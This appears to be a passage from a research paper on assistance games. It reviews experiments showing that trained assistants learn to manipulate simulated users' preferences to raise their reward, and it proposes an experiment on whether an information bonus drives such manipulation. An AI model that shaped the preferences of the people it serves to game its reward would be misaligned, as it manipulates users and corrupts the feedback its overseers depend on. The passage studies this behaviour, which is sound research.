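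The experiments by Shi and colleagues make it risky to assume, as the theory does, that people's stated preferences stay fixed while they use an assistant. Those by Williams and colleagues show that training can teach an assistant to influence the source of its reward when doing so increases that reward, at least with simulated people. This matters for any assistance game in which the assistant can affect θ and the designer scores it by real-time reward.

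None of these experiments varied a reward for information, so the prediction that a large bonus leads an assistant to unsettle people remains untested. The systems closest to the theory can't test it as they stand, because REVOIR chooses questions by their value but has no training objective of its own, and AssistanceZero learned to build houses whose plans it could not alter. A researcher could extend AssistanceZero's building game so that the simulated builder's plan changes in response to what the assistant builds, then train assistants with and without an information bonus. Repeating the training with a fixed plan would show how much of any difference depended on the assistant being able to change what the builder wanted.
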